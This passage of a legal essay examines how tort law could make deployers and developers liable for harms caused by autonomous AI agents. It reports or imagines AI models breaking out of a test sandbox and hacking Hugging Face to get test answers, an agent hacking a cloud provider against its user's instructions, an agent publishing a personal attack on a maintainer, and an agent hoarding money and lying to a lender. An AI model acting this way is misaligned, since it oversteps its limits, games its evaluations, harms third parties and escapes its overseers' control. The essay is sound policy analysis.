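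Negligence has a more serious weakness for agents that handle money. In *Ultramares Corp. v. Touche* (1931), a lender lost money after relying on a careless audit that accountants had prepared for someone else, and the New York Court of Appeals rejected its negligence claim. Ramakrishnan applies the case to a model that defrauds a stranger to keep its user's online business profitable. The developer generally owes the stranger no duty to prevent a purely financial loss, however carelessly it tested the model.

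Respondeat superior could fill this gap, because the fraud would count as the agent's own tort and the stranger would not need to prove that the company had a duty to prevent it. Ramakrishnan calls this a genuine advantage. He would still rather extend negligence, since a company that botched the model's testing may also deserve to pay, and it would be odd to call that company the model's employer. But a trading agent's torts will mostly cost people money rather than injure them, and ordinary negligence law often gives victims of such losses no remedy. Respondeat superior would therefore serve victims of commercial agents better than existing negligence law, though courts would struggle to decide when an agent was careless.

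### When the agent chooses its own means

Lawyers distinguish an employee's detour from a frolic. A delivery driver who goes two streets out of his way for coffee is on a detour, and his employer remains liable for his torts. If he abandons his deliveries and drives to the beach, he is on a frolic, and his employer is not liable.

Lior denies that AI agents have either. In her view, they exist only to carry out tasks that humans give them, so everything they do falls within the scope of the principal's liability, even when they depart from the assigned task. In *AI Entities as AI Agents* (2020), she had already preferred comparing them to human agents rather than to products, animals or slaves.

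*Acting with AI* uses the term "autonomous drift" for cases where an agent replaces the user's goal with another, and it treats this drift as a frolic. The user's liability then ends, and the developer becomes strictly liable for a defective design. To identify drift, a court would check the agent's log for a chain of steps connecting the harmful act to the user's goal.

The log may not show clearly whether an agent's harmful act was part of its job. In February 2026 a software maintainer reported that an AI coding agent had published a blog post attacking him personally after its proposed code was rejected. The agent's operator had reportedly told it to find bugs, propose fixes and blog, and had not read the post before it appeared. Blogging was part of the job, but attacking the maintainer did nothing to fix bugs. *Acting with AI* classifies the incident as delegation that shifted towards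 drift.

The trading firm wanted prices, and its agent broke into the wholesaler's system to collect them, so this would not be drift. But the paper's comparison with independent contractors would apply, and the firm might still escape liability. Under this framework, a deployer that gave sensible instructions and ignored no warnings could usually pass the loss to the developer, whether or not its agent had drifted.

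Lior's position is simpler and better for victims, but her premise that humans code an agent's purposes into it fits older software better than language models. Weil expects that if an AI system pursued a goal its developers had not intended it to acquire in training, its conduct would probably fall outside the scope of employment, even if the law treated the system as capable of committing torts.

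Suppose the trading firm's agent began moving money into an account that only the agent could use, for reasons unrelated to trading, and lied to a lender to keep the account open. People who worry about AI-held wealth have particular reason to fear this behaviour. Yet under the purpose test, the firm could argue that the agent was working for itself, and the lender's claim would fail.

The lender would have a stronger case under the characteristic-risk test. Unintended goals are a known hazard of the way developers train these systems, so the hazard arguably belongs to the business of using them. Ramakrishnan thinks it would strain the doctrine to hold a user liable if an agent sent to buy party supplies defrauded a stranger in an unrelated conversation. Holding the user liable would strain Friendly's version less. A shooting over the sailor's marriage would have been a private matter with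 little connection to the Coast Guard, but it is hard to think of anything an AI agent does that is private in this way. A court that followed *Bushey* would probably reach a conclusion close to Lior's without having to accept her account of how agents work.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, announced that an autonomous AI system had broken into its computers. Five days later OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, said the attackers were its own models. OpenAI had been testing their hacking ability with some safeguards relaxed. The models had used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet from an isolated test environment. By Weil's account, they attacked Hugging Face to get the test's solutions. OpenAI had both developed and deployed the models, so the case does not require deciding whether the developer or the deployer should answer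 for them.

Weil thinks the attack would have been within the scope of employment if tort law applied to AI systems. He compares the models to a nightclub bouncer who breaks a customer's arm while working the door. The club is liable for that, but would not be if the bouncer left his post to attack a romantic rival. The models used forbidden means to get a high score on a test that OpenAI had given them, rather like the bus driver in *Limpus*.

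OpenAI could object that it wanted an honest measurement, which stolen answers would ruin. This might be a good argument if a human employee had carried out the attack. Someone who hacks another company to cheat on an internal exercise may be trying to advance her own career, and Weil is perhaps too confident that her employer would be liable. But the models had no careers to advance. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) quotes a statement in which OpenAI attributed the activity to "models resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks", and OpenAI had set those tasks. The purpose test therefore probably covers the attack.

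The characteristic-risk test covers it more easily. A company that tests its models' hacking ability with weakened safeguards creates an obvious risk that the models will hack someone. According to *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*, an AFP report in The Straits Times, the developers had not anticipated that the models would leave their test environment. That might help OpenAI against a negligence claim, but it would matter less under *Bushey*, where Friendly did not require the government to have foreseen that a sailor would turn those particular wheels.

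At present, neither test would help Hugging Face, because the models cannot commit a tort, so OpenAI has no tort to be vicariously liable for. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which lets some victims of hacking sue, requires intentional access, and no court has decided how that requirement applies when software breaks in without a human's direction. The most likely claim would be negligence, but Weil doubts it would be easy to prove, because relaxing the safeguards may have been a reasonable way to test the models and OpenAI holds most of the evidence.

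Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, has said he has no plans to sue, The Indian Express reported, but he has also called for a way to hold companies accountable for such attacks. A public-interest law nonprofit sued OpenAI in California, alleging that the company knew hundreds of its agents were out of control, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. California's attorney general then sued on 16 November 2026, claiming public nuisance and unfair competition. He called the attack "the predictable result of an internal culture" that put growth ahead of safety, in a statement quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any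 profits from the conduct. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified.

Both suits accuse OpenAI of its own failures, so even if they succeed, they may do little to establish that a careful company is liable for an AI agent's torts as it would be for an employee's. A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced in October 2026 also depends on fault. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, an operator would be liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage. A developer would be liable for failing to take reasonable precautions when it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack. California's AB 316 already prevents defendants from relying on an AI system's autonomy as a complete defence, but the claimant must still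 establish that a tort was committed.

### Animals, reservoirs and explosives

Some older rules impose strict liability without any analogy to employment. The keeper of a tiger pays for the injuries it causes, no matter how strong the cage was. The traditional common-law rule makes a dog's owner strictly liable only if he knew, or had reason to know, that this particular dog was dangerous, though many American states have replaced that rule by statute.

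A trading agent with no history of causing harm looks more like the dog. But thousands of agents may run on the same model, so one agent's misconduct is a warning about the others. The Hugging Face attack also put other companies on notice. Ryan Calo, a law professor quoted in The Straits Times, said that proving such incidents foreseeable "shouldn't be so hard now that it's begun to happen". He was discussing future lawsuits generally, and his point would also help claimants in negligence.

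In *Rylands v. Fletcher* (1868), an English mill owner hired contractors to build a reservoir. They failed to seal some old mine shafts beneath it, and the water burst through and flooded a neighbour's mine. The mill owner had not been careless, but the House of Lords held him liable for bringing onto his land something likely to do damage if it escaped. The decision is useful to the proposal because he could not avoid liability by blaming his contractors. But English courts have since narrowed the rule, and the High Court of Australia absorbed it into negligence in 1994. The rule also concerns dangerous things that escape from someone's land. That description could be stretched to fit OpenAI's models, but not the trading firm's agent, which the firm deliberately sent onto the internet.

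American law has a broader category of abnormally dangerous activities, which includes blasting with explosives, and Weil argues that developing the most advanced AI models belongs in it. OpenAI's models broke into another company's servers even though OpenAI had trained them to avoid such conduct and had restricted their internet access. Strict liability exists for dangers that remain after reasonable precautions, and the incident is good evidence that some AI testing creates dangers of this kind.

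The argument for strict liability based on abnormally dangerous activity is much weaker for an agent that trades and buys computing time. Under the American Law Institute's current formulation, such an activity must create a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common use. Most of the trading agent's victims would lose money, which is not physical harm. The common-use requirement would also become harder to meet as agents spread. Cars kill many people, but drivers are generally liable only for negligence because driving is ordinary. If courts treated AI agents the same way, strict liability would be least available once agents managed a large share of the world's assets. Using strict liability as a barrier to AI-held wealth would therefore probably require legislation.

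### From vicarious liability to strict liability

Respondeat superior holds an employer liable even if the employer did nothing wrong, but only when the employee has committed a tort. Suppose the wholesaler had mislabelled its customer records as temporary files, and the trading firm's agent, which this time had permission to use the system, deleted them while tidying up. A careful human employee might have done the same. The firm would owe nothing under respondeat superior, because there would be no tort. Under strict deployer liability it would owe the 50,000 dollars, unless the rule allowed a reduction for the wholesaler's own mistake.

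As agents improve, strict liability could become more burdensome relative to respondeat superior. For example, an agent might cause outsiders $100,000 of harm a year, including $30,000 from conduct that would be a tort if a human had done it. A newer agent might cause $50,000 of harm, including only $5,000 from such conduct. The deployer's liability would fall by half under the strict rule and by five-sixths under respondeat superior. If courts judged agents by the standard of a careful human, a very careful agent could eventually run a large fund with almost no vicarious liability, even though it still occasionally harmed people.

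Strict deployer liability would also end arguments about scope of employment and independent contractors. A firm would have to pay a lender its agent deceived, even if the agent was pursuing its own goal.

Strict liability for an agent's torts would also have to be limited to certain kinds of harm. The trading firm's agent may cost competitors money every day by offering better prices, and nobody thinks the firm should compensate them. The law would therefore have to specify which interests it protects, such as property, bodily safety and freedom from deception, and then drop the requirement of fault. Deception is harder to cover this way, because fraud normally requires the speaker to know that a statement is false. Without that requirement, the firm could be liable for every innocent mistake its agent made in a conversation about prices.

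Legislators may prefer a narrower rule. Weil describes bills in Rhode Island and New York based on the principle that someone should be liable when an AI system does something that would be a tort if a human did it. If no user or intermediary intended the conduct or was negligent, the developer would pay, however careful it had been. A version aimed at deployers would make the trading firm pay for a fraud by its agent, but not for the mislabelled files. Courts would still have to decide what standard of care to apply to software.

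## Which person in the supply chain is the deployer

Any rule that makes "the deployer" pay needs a test for who that is, and an AI agent usually has several companies behind it. Suppose the trading firm's agent runs on one company's language model and uses a second company's software to operate a web browser. A third company combines the two into a trading agent and sells subscriptions. The firm subscribes and connects the agent to its account, and one of its employees types in the instructions. When the agent deletes the wholesaler's records, each of these parties can point to a decision that another party made.

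### What each of them controls

IMDA's working group listed what the people in such a chain can and cannot influence. The model developer chooses the training data, trains the model and tests its safety. It can train the model not to break into computers, but it may not know that anyone is using it to trade. It can cut off a customer if it sells access over the internet, but not once it has released the model for anyone to download. The tool provider controls how its browser software works, but not when an agent will use it. The system builder writes the agent's standing instructions and decides whether to include features such as an approval button.

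The trading firm decides which accounts and files the agent can reach, whether it may delete files or only read them, and who must approve its actions. The employee chooses the wording of each task. One party often holds more than one of these roles, as OpenAI did in the Hugging Face attack.

The developer has the most influence over the agent's general behavior, while the people nearest the task know most about what could go wrong with it. There is a good case for suing the developer to prevent accidents, because one improvement to the model affects every agent that runs on it. To limit AI-held wealth, it is better to sue whoever decided which assets the agent could use without review. The developer is unlikely to have made that decision about a particular 200,000 dollars, because it would not know the money existed.

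In the example, that person is the trading firm. It should still count as the deployer if an employee started the agent without telling anyone. Dickinson Wright notes that this sometimes happens. Otherwise the firm would gain by not asking what its staff were running. The result is different under this test when a company uses its own agent to invest its customers' deposits. The customers hand over the money, but the company decides whether a human reviews the trades, so the company is the deployer.

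### Alice's agent

IMDA's group tested fault and strict liability on a hypothetical case. Alice uses an agent from Company Y that operates a browser by clicking and typing, as a person would. She lets it read a document, stored with cloud company Z, that contains her phone number and card details. Each time she gives the agent a new task, she tells it to ask before doing anything sensitive or high-impact.

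Alice asks the agent to sign her up for a popular class when booking opens at midnight. Z's service is down for maintenance then, so the agent hacks into Z's servers to get the document. The hack prolongs the outage and exposes other customers' files, and some of those customers have their identities stolen. The agent wrote in its reasoning that it would normally have consulted Alice first, but she was asleep and the class might soon be full.

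Under negligence law, Z and its customers might fail to show that Y owed them a duty of care, because a duty to anyone whom Y's agent might hack would be close to a duty to the whole world. If Y did owe them a duty, they would have to show what it should have done differently, such as testing how often the agent disregarded instructions. They might also argue that the model developer should have trained the model better or warned Y about its weaknesses. The browser software worked as intended, so its maker is probably not liable unless it should have blocked a website that the agent used for the hack.

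Alice did more than many users would. The group suggested judging her as a "reasonable non-technical user" and questioned whether such a person should have to watch an agent constantly. Companies have trouble doing so too. Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that studies AI models, told a Senate subcommittee that agents often do too much, too quickly, for humans to supervise in detail (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident*).

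The claimants would also have to show that their kind of loss was foreseeable. That could be difficult, because hacking a cloud company is an extreme way for an assistant to book a class. Some of IMDA's group replied that the type of harm generally has to be foreseeable, but the way it came about does not. A company with a trading agent should expect that the agent may lose people money, even if it does not expect the agent to steal. That argument is weaker for an assistant that books classes. The group accepted that everyone in the chain might have taken reasonable care, in which case Z and its customers would probably bear their own losses.

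Strict liability would avoid most of these questions, but lawmakers would first have to choose a defendant. Alice put the agent to work for her own purposes, so a strict rule for deployers, read literally, would make her pay Z and every victim of identity theft. IMDA's group considered calling her a deployer but decided to keep her as a "user". This follows the EU's AI Act, whose definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional activities.

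The same exemption would leave a gap in a barrier to AI-held wealth, because someone who gives an agent ten million dollars of savings to invest may also be acting privately. An exemption based on the value of the assets the agent controls would work better, because it would protect Alice, whose card has a payment limit, but not the investor.

### One defendant, several, or one that pays first

Under a single-defendant rule, the trading firm alone would owe the wholesaler 50,000 dollars. The rule is simple and gives the firm the strongest reason to supervise its agent. But the wholesaler gets nothing if the firm is insolvent, and the developer has less reason to improve its model.

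IMDA explains that under a joint rule, the developer, the system builder and the deployer might share liability from the start. The wholesaler could sue any of them, and they would then divide the cost in separate proceedings according to their responsibility. The wholesaler would have a better chance of being paid, but the defendants could spend years arguing over technical evidence.

Under a pay-first rule, one company, perhaps the richest or the one closest to the accident, compensates the victim and then recovers from the others. If the trading firm pays the victim 50,000 dollars and later recovers 30,000 dollars from the developer, it bears 20,000 dollars of the loss plus its legal costs. A firm that expected this would spend less on preventing the accident than one that expected to bear the full loss.

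An American bill, the AI LEAD Act, would instead make the developer primarily liable. National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) lists strict liability among the claims developers would face. Deployers could ask a court to dismiss them if the developer was available and solvent. According to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary, a deployer would be liable if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. A trading firm that used its agent as sold would usually owe nothing, so it could leave the agent unsupervised without increasing its own liability.

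The best arrangement for limiting AI-held wealth is probably to make the deployer pay first and let it recover only the losses it can trace to a defect in the model or the agent. The deployer would then bear the cost of harm done by an agent with no provable defect, which is the case negligence law handles worst.

IMDA's group disagreed about whether strict liability suits agents. One concern was that the liability would be "unscoped", because an agent's mistake can spread from one computer system to another, whereas a faulty kettle injures people near it. Companies might avoid agents if they could not estimate what they might owe. People who want companies to delegate less to unsupervised agents would welcome part of that effect, but open-ended liability would also discourage firms from using agents for tasks that involve no control over wealth, such as sorting customer complaints.

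The group suggested several ways to narrow the rule, such as applying it only to high-risk uses or only to losses within one or two steps of the agent's act. With a one-step limit, Z could probably recover for its downtime, but the victims of identity theft might not. Limiting the rule to dealings between businesses and consumers would remove the wholesaler's claim against the trading firm. A fixed cap on damages would make the rule a poor barrier to AI-held wealth, because the largest deployers, whose agents control the most wealth, could most easily treat the cap as a cost of doing business.

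The other concern was moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the cost. If Y paid for everything, Alice would have less reason to add her own safeguards. If the trading firm were the only defendant, the developer could sell a badly tested model and leave its customers to pay for the damage. Some members also objected that strict liability treats careful and careless companies alike. This objection seems weaker, because a company that tests its agents well should cause fewer accidents and so pay less often.

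### How contracts move the cost

Companies in the chain already divide these losses by contract, often making the customer bear them. In IMDA's hypothetical, Y's terms make users responsible for what the agent does. Dickinson Wright reports that the terms of one of the biggest builders of AI agents now make the business customer "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes.

Those terms do not stop the wholesaler from suing the builder, because the wholesaler never agreed to them. They matter afterwards, especially if the trading firm has also given the builder an indemnity, a promise to cover claims by outsiders. If the wholesaler won 50,000 dollars from the builder, the builder could then collect the same sum from the trading firm.

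If the wholesaler sues the firm first, the firm may be unable to recover much of the cost from its AI vendor. Mondaq gives the example of a company that pays an AI vendor $100,000 a year under a contract that caps the vendor's liability at the last twelve months' fees. If the trading firm pays $6,000 a year under a similar contract, it could recover at most $6,000 of the $50,000. A pay-first rule would then work almost like a single-defendant rule, unless the law overrode the cap. The AI LEAD Act's text includes a title on "unconscionable liability limitations".

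These contracts put much of the cost on the deployer, as strict deployer liability would, but they cannot replace the rule because they only divide liability that already exists. If nobody was careless and the wholesaler has no claim, the builder has no liability to pass on. Who bears the cost also depends on bargaining power. A large bank might persuade the builder to indemnify it, and would then have less reason to supervise its agent than a small trading firm that uses the same software without an indemnity.

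*Mobley v. Workday*, a federal case in California, pushes some liability back towards vendors. Job applicants allege that Workday's hiring software discriminated against them by age, race, sex and disability. Workday replied that it was a software vendor, not their employer. The court allowed claims to proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent, because they had delegated screening and recommending candidates to its tools. In May 2025 it gave preliminary approval for a nationwide group of applicants over 40 to pursue age claims together, and in June 2026 it let significant parts of an amended case continue, according to Mondaq. None of these rulings decided whether Workday had discriminated.

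The court applied the word "agent" to Workday the company, not to its software. The theory also relies on employment statutes that define an employer to include its agents. Negligence law has no such definition, so the wholesaler could not simply use the theory to sue the company that built the trading agent. The case also does not release the employers who used the software, so if the applicants win, both Workday and those employers may be liable.

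### Current law and bills

None of the main American and European measures would make deployers strictly liable for all the financial harm that their agents cause.

| Measure | Status | Strict? | Who may be liable | Losses covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's AB 316 | In force since 1 January 2026 | No | Anyone who developed, modified or used the AI | Whatever the underlying claim covers |
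| AI Agent Accountability Act (US) | Announced on 1 October 2026; still a proposal on 18 November | No | Operators and developers | Damage or loss from hacking |
| AI LEAD Act (US) | Proposed in 2025 | For some claims against developers | Mainly developers | Harm to businesses and consumers |
| EU's revised Product Liability Directive | Applies to new products from 9 December 2026 | Yes, if the product is defective | Manufacturers, importers and some sellers | Injury and damage to private property or data, but not pure economic loss |
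| EU's AI Liability Directive | Withdrawn | No | Providers and users of AI | Whatever national fault-based law covers |

AB 316 stops the trading firm from blaming its agent's autonomy, but still allows other defences, including arguments about causation and foreseeability. The firm could argue from the same facts that no careful company would have foreseen the break-in. If a court agreed, the wholesaler would lose its negligence claim.

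Senators Hawley and Murphy's AI Agent Accountability Act would build on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. MeriTalk reports that it would add criminal as well as civil liability for developers, and let federal and state attorneys general sue to block operators and developers from further offences. The wholesaler's cost of restoring its records looks like the kind of loss the Act would cover. A lender that an agent deceived without hacking would need a different claim.

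Krishnan describes Hawley as pushing for strict developer liability, but Hawley describes his bill as targeting recklessness. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* quotes him as wanting to make companies liable when they design agents "in a reckless fashion", and users liable when they deploy them recklessly. A careful trading firm would not be liable under that standard.

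Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) still listed the bill as a proposal on 18 November, along with Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act, which would also create claims against operators and developers over hacking. Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. The new Congress will have Democratic majorities and a Republican president, so Crowell & Moring call the scope and timing of any new laws uncertain.

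The EU's revised Product Liability Directive imposes strict liability for defective software, but it would do little for victims of agents that handle money. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property not used exclusively for work, or loss of data not used professionally. The wholesaler is a company and lost business records, so it has no claim. A person whom an agent defrauds has no claim either, because the directive does not cover pure economic loss, meaning financial loss that does not follow from injury or damage to property. The trading firm would normally not be liable under the directive unless it had modified the agent so heavily that it counted as a manufacturer.

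The withdrawn AI Liability Directive would have applied to companies that use AI as well as those that supply it. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. A claimant would still have had to establish the fault itself. Without the directive, claims against European deployers depend mostly on each country's tort law.

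### Tracing an agent to a person

The wholesaler has to find the defendant, whichever party is liable under the law. The wholesaler's server log may show only a network address and the time of the deletion. The address might belong to a cloud company, whose records show which customer rented the machine, and that customer's records might show that it was running the trading firm's agent. Each company may refuse to disclose its records without a court order, or may already have deleted them.

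Arbel and colleagues call the link between an AI system's action and a human "thin identity", and compare it to the rules that require banks to check who their customers are. A digitally signed certificate, like the one a supplier could use to check an agent's spending limit, can provide this link if it names the person responsible. In the AI-run companies that Arbel and colleagues propose, an action legally counts as the company's only if it carries the company's certificate. An AI manager could give the agents below it narrower permissions, and anyone could still trace their actions to the company's human owners.

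Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act would have NIST, America's standards agency, identify or develop standards for checking the identity, registration and actions of consumers' agents (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). The bill leaves open who pays if an agent exceeds its authority. A draft of it included a Federal Trade Commission registry of trusted agents, according to CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says*.

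Certificates work best for contracts, because a supplier can refuse an order that arrives without one. An agent that breaks in through a security flaw doesn't need a certificate, so its victims have to identify the deployer from other clues. In May 2026 an attack involving hundreds of packages forced RubyGems, a public software registry, to pause new registrations. Dickinson Wright reports that independent researchers later linked the attack to a swarm of OpenAI's agents, partly because some package names contained the letters "oai". OpenAI has said it is investigating. An attacker could choose package names that hide an agent's origin or falsely implicate OpenAI.

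Swarms, groups of agents that work on a task together, make the deployer harder to trace. In a story by Arbel and colleagues, set in 2030, a user lets an AI agent improve a slow internet connection. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out a group of small, openly released models. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the home network has been connecting through a defence contractor's network. The small models no longer exist, and nobody claims the agent that approved the connection.

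Strict deployer liability would make part of this problem easier. If the trading firm had started all seventeen copies, the wholesaler would not need to know which one deleted its records or where the mistake began. It would only have to show that one of the firm's agents was the cause. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a record of each time one agent hands work to another, which would help when several companies' agents work together. But deployers would keep many of these records themselves, and a deployer facing a large claim has a reason to get rid of them.

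Copies also create a risk that the wrong person pays. Thousands of customers may run the same model, so identifying the model does not identify the deployer. Arbel and colleagues imagine a single user who removes a model's safeguards and has it start fifteen copies of an open model, which trick another person's agent into carrying out a break-in. The tricked agent's user could defend a negligence claim by showing that she had been careful, but care is no defence under strict liability. A strict rule therefore needs either better evidence of who was behind an attack or a defence for people whose agents were hijacked.

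When a model is openly released, its developer may be unable to identify who deployed it. A developer that sells access to its model usually has an account and payment details for each customer, but someone who downloads a model can run it on a private computer, alter it and delete it afterwards. Speakers at a Washington event warned that liability may also be harder to establish when several people have modified an open model (Keith 2026, *Panel*). In Europe, the victim may not be able to sue whoever released the model either, because the Product Liability Directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

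Lawmakers could presume that the deployer is whoever owns the account or credential that the agent used, unless that person proves it was stolen. This would work for most agents that handle money, since they pay for computing power and data through accounts in somebody's name. But a downloaded model that holds its own Bitcoin key and rents computers from a company that asks for no identification could keep earning and spending while its victims had nobody to sue.

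## How liability changes the decision to leave an agent unsupervised

Suppose the wholesaler traces the agent to the trading firm and the law makes the firm pay. Xu predicted that the firm would then keep tight control of its next agent. Whether it would depends on how much that control costs and how much of the harm the firm expects to pay for.

### Care and activity level

Drivers can cause fewer accidents by driving more carefully or by driving less. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, calls these the level of care and the level of activity, and shows that liability rules affect them differently. Under negligence, a driver who takes due care pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, so he ignores them when he decides how far to drive. Under strict liability, he pays for every accident he causes, so he makes a trip only if it is worth more to him than the harm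 he expects to pay for.

In Shavell's notation, a driver who takes care x and drives y miles gets a benefit of a(x, y), and each mile causes others an expected loss of l(x). Under negligence, a careful driver chooses the mileage that maximises a(x, y). Under strict liability, he maximises a(x, y) − y·l(x), which is also the benefit to society net of victims' losses.

Courts could in theory treat driving too much as negligence. Shavell thinks they don't because they know too little to decide how many miles each person ought to drive. They would have the same trouble with AI agents. A judge can ask whether the trading firm should have stopped its agent from deleting files, but would struggle to say whether it should have given the agent $50,000 instead of $200,000. Choices like the size of that budget determine how much wealth agents control, and courts applying negligence law mostly don't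 review them.

Strict liability has a corresponding weakness, because victims who expect full compensation have no reason to reduce their own activity. Shavell therefore prefers strict liability where controlling the injurer's activity matters more than controlling the victim's. He suggests that this explains the strict rules for wild animals and unusually hazardous activities, where the injurer does something distinctive while the victim goes about ordinary life. The wholesaler is a victim of this kind, since nobody would want it to keep fewer customer records.

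American law restricts strict liability to uncommon activities, and running an AI agent may not stay uncommon for long. Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, argues that courts are wrong to impose this restriction. His earlier reasoning supports this view, because people can do too much of even a common activity when someone else bears part of the cost.

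### A worked example

A distribution company with enough assets to pay a large judgment might let an AI agent order stock and pay suppliers, which would add $60,000 a year to the company's profits. Without supervision, the agent would have a 1% chance each year of causing other people a $5 million loss, perhaps by spreading malicious software to the suppliers' computers. An employee who reviewed the agent's actions before they took effect would cost $30,000 a year and cut the chance to 0.2%.

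If the company pays for none of the harm, supervision only reduces its profit, from $60,000 to $30,000, so it leaves the agent unsupervised. Under full liability, an unsupervised agent adds an expected bill of $50,000 (1% of $5 million), which reduces the company's expected profit to $10,000. Supervision cuts the expected bill to $10,000 and leaves the company $20,000 after it pays the employee, so it supervises.

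More generally, supervision pays when

(p₁ − p₂) × L > c

where p₁ is the chance of a loss without supervision, p₂ is the chance with it, L is the amount the deployer would have to pay, and c is the cost of supervision. In the example, 0.8% of $5 million is $40,000, which is more than the $30,000 cost.

The company also has to decide whether the agent is worth using at all. Suppose supervision costs $55,000 and the unsupervised risk is 1.5%. The unsupervised agent now loses the company $15,000 a year on average. Supervising the agent reduces that loss to $5,000, but the company still loses money, so it doesn't use the agent.

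The table also includes negligence, on the assumption that a court would find the company careless if it left the agent unsupervised and careful if it paid for the review.

| Supervision cost and unsupervised risk | Rule | Net gain unsupervised | Net gain supervised | Company's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $30,000 and 1% | No liability | $60,000 | $30,000 | Unsupervised agent |
| $30,000 and 1% | Negligence | $10,000 | $30,000 | Supervised agent |
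| $30,000 and 1% | Strict liability | $10,000 | $20,000 | Supervised agent |
| $55,000 and 1.5% | No liability | $60,000 | $5,000 | Unsupervised agent |
| $55,000 and 1.5% | Negligence | −$15,000 | $5,000 | Supervised agent |
| $55,000 and 1.5% | Strict liability | −$15,000 | −$5,000 | No agent |

When supervision is cheap, negligence and strict liability lead to the same choice. Someone who only wanted more supervision might accept a negligence rule, as long as courts could tell whether the agent had been supervised. The rules lead to different choices when supervision costs $55,000. The supervised agent then earns the company $5,000 a year but causes other people $10,000 of expected harm. Under negligence the company keeps using it, because the victims bear that harm.

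Even strict liability doesn't always lead to supervision. If the employee costs $45,000 and the unsupervised risk is 1%, the company keeps $10,000 by leaving the agent alone and only $5,000 by supervising it, so it will choose to pay for the occasional disaster. Xu describes an extreme case in which an agent pays $0.001 for a single answer from a model and human oversight costs far more than the payment. A person could still review the day's total, but not each payment before it left the account.

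Cheaper precautions can also make human review not worth its cost. Suppose a software filter costs $5,000 a year and cuts the risk from 1% to 0.3%. With the filter alone, the company keeps $40,000. Adding the employee would cut the risk only from 0.3% to 0.2%, which saves $5,000 but costs $30,000. The company would therefore buy the filter and leave the agent's spending without human review.

Strict liability may encourage companies to leave agents unsupervised. Shavell points out that a negligence rule gives companies too little reason to invest in safety research when courts leave such research out of the standard of care. Strict liability gives them more reason to invest, and some of the research will produce tools that make human reviewers unnecessary.

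### What the deployer can see

*The Economics of Vicarious Liability* (Sykes, 1984) examines when making a principal liable leads its human agents to take more care. The legal rule would make little difference if agents could pay any judgment and could easily agree with their principals on who bore the cost. The rule matters when agents have little money, because a business can then profit from using people whose victims can't collect damages. A deployer can't leave its AI agent liable for the damages in this way, so it has to take the precautions itself.

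Liability's effect on an employee's care depends on what the principal can observe. If it can easily see whether she takes precautions, it can order her to take them and dismiss her if she doesn't. If it can see only whether an accident happened, it has to reward her for avoiding accidents or penalise her for causing them, and a penalty has little effect on someone who already can't pay. Liability could even make her less careful. It makes her work less profitable to the principal, so her pay may fall, and then she has less to lose from an accident. Sykes thinks this effect is usually small. Even where liability doesn't improve care, it tends to shrink the business to a size at which its prices cover the harm it does.

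Software can record everything an AI agent does at almost no cost, but understanding the record takes much longer than making it. The distribution company can see at once that its agent is about to pay a new supplier $40,000, but an employee may need an hour to find out whether the supplier is genuine.

Liability should therefore increase supervision most for actions that are rare, large and easy to judge in advance, such as transfers to new accounts or the deletion of files. It should increase supervision less for an agent that makes thousands of small trades a day, because the deployer can realistically only accept the risk or not use the agent. Spot checks are a middle option, but Sykes notes that they leave a human agent some room to ignore instructions unnoticed. The same is true of an AI agent whose orders someone reads once a week.

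### How much the deployer expects to pay

In the worked example, the company pays for all the harm. Supervision that costs $30,000 is worthwhile only if the company expects to pay at least 75% of the $5 million. Many deployers could reasonably expect to pay less than that. Some victims, like Hugging Face, have no plans to sue. Others never discover the harm. If an agent overcharges 20,000 customers by three dollars each, perhaps none of them will investigate.

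Higher damages could make up for losses that victims don't recover. If victims recover only half of all losses, doubling each award restores the deployer's incentive to prevent them. *Insuring emerging risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo et al., 2024) proposes expanding punitive damages to address uninsurable catastrophic risks. But courts normally reserve punitive damages for serious misconduct, so using them against a careful deployer would be a considerable change.

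Insurance can also remove the reason to supervise. Suppose an insurer charges the distribution company $50,000 a year whether or not anyone reviews the agent's actions. The company then makes $10,000 without the employee and loses $20,000 with her. If the insurer cut the premium to $10,000 for a supervised agent, the company would again choose supervision, so much depends on how insurers design their policies. A flat premium still discourages companies from using agents at all. If the risk without supervision were 1.5%, the premium would be at least $75,000, and the company would stop using the agent.

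Driving provides some evidence on both points. In *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws in Traffic Fatalities*, Cohen and Dehejia studied the American states and the District of Columbia from 1970 to 1998, when many states made drivers buy insurance and some adopted no-fault laws, which restrict accident victims' right to sue. Cohen and Dehejia found that insurance led to more deaths, and that the reduction in liability under no-fault laws raised traffic deaths by about 6%. Drivers have a strong reason to avoid crashes even if they never pay damages, because a crash could kill them. A deployer's staff run no such risk from a bad payment, so liability may matter more to them. However, the study covers individual motorists, so it is only indirect evidence about companies that delegate to software.

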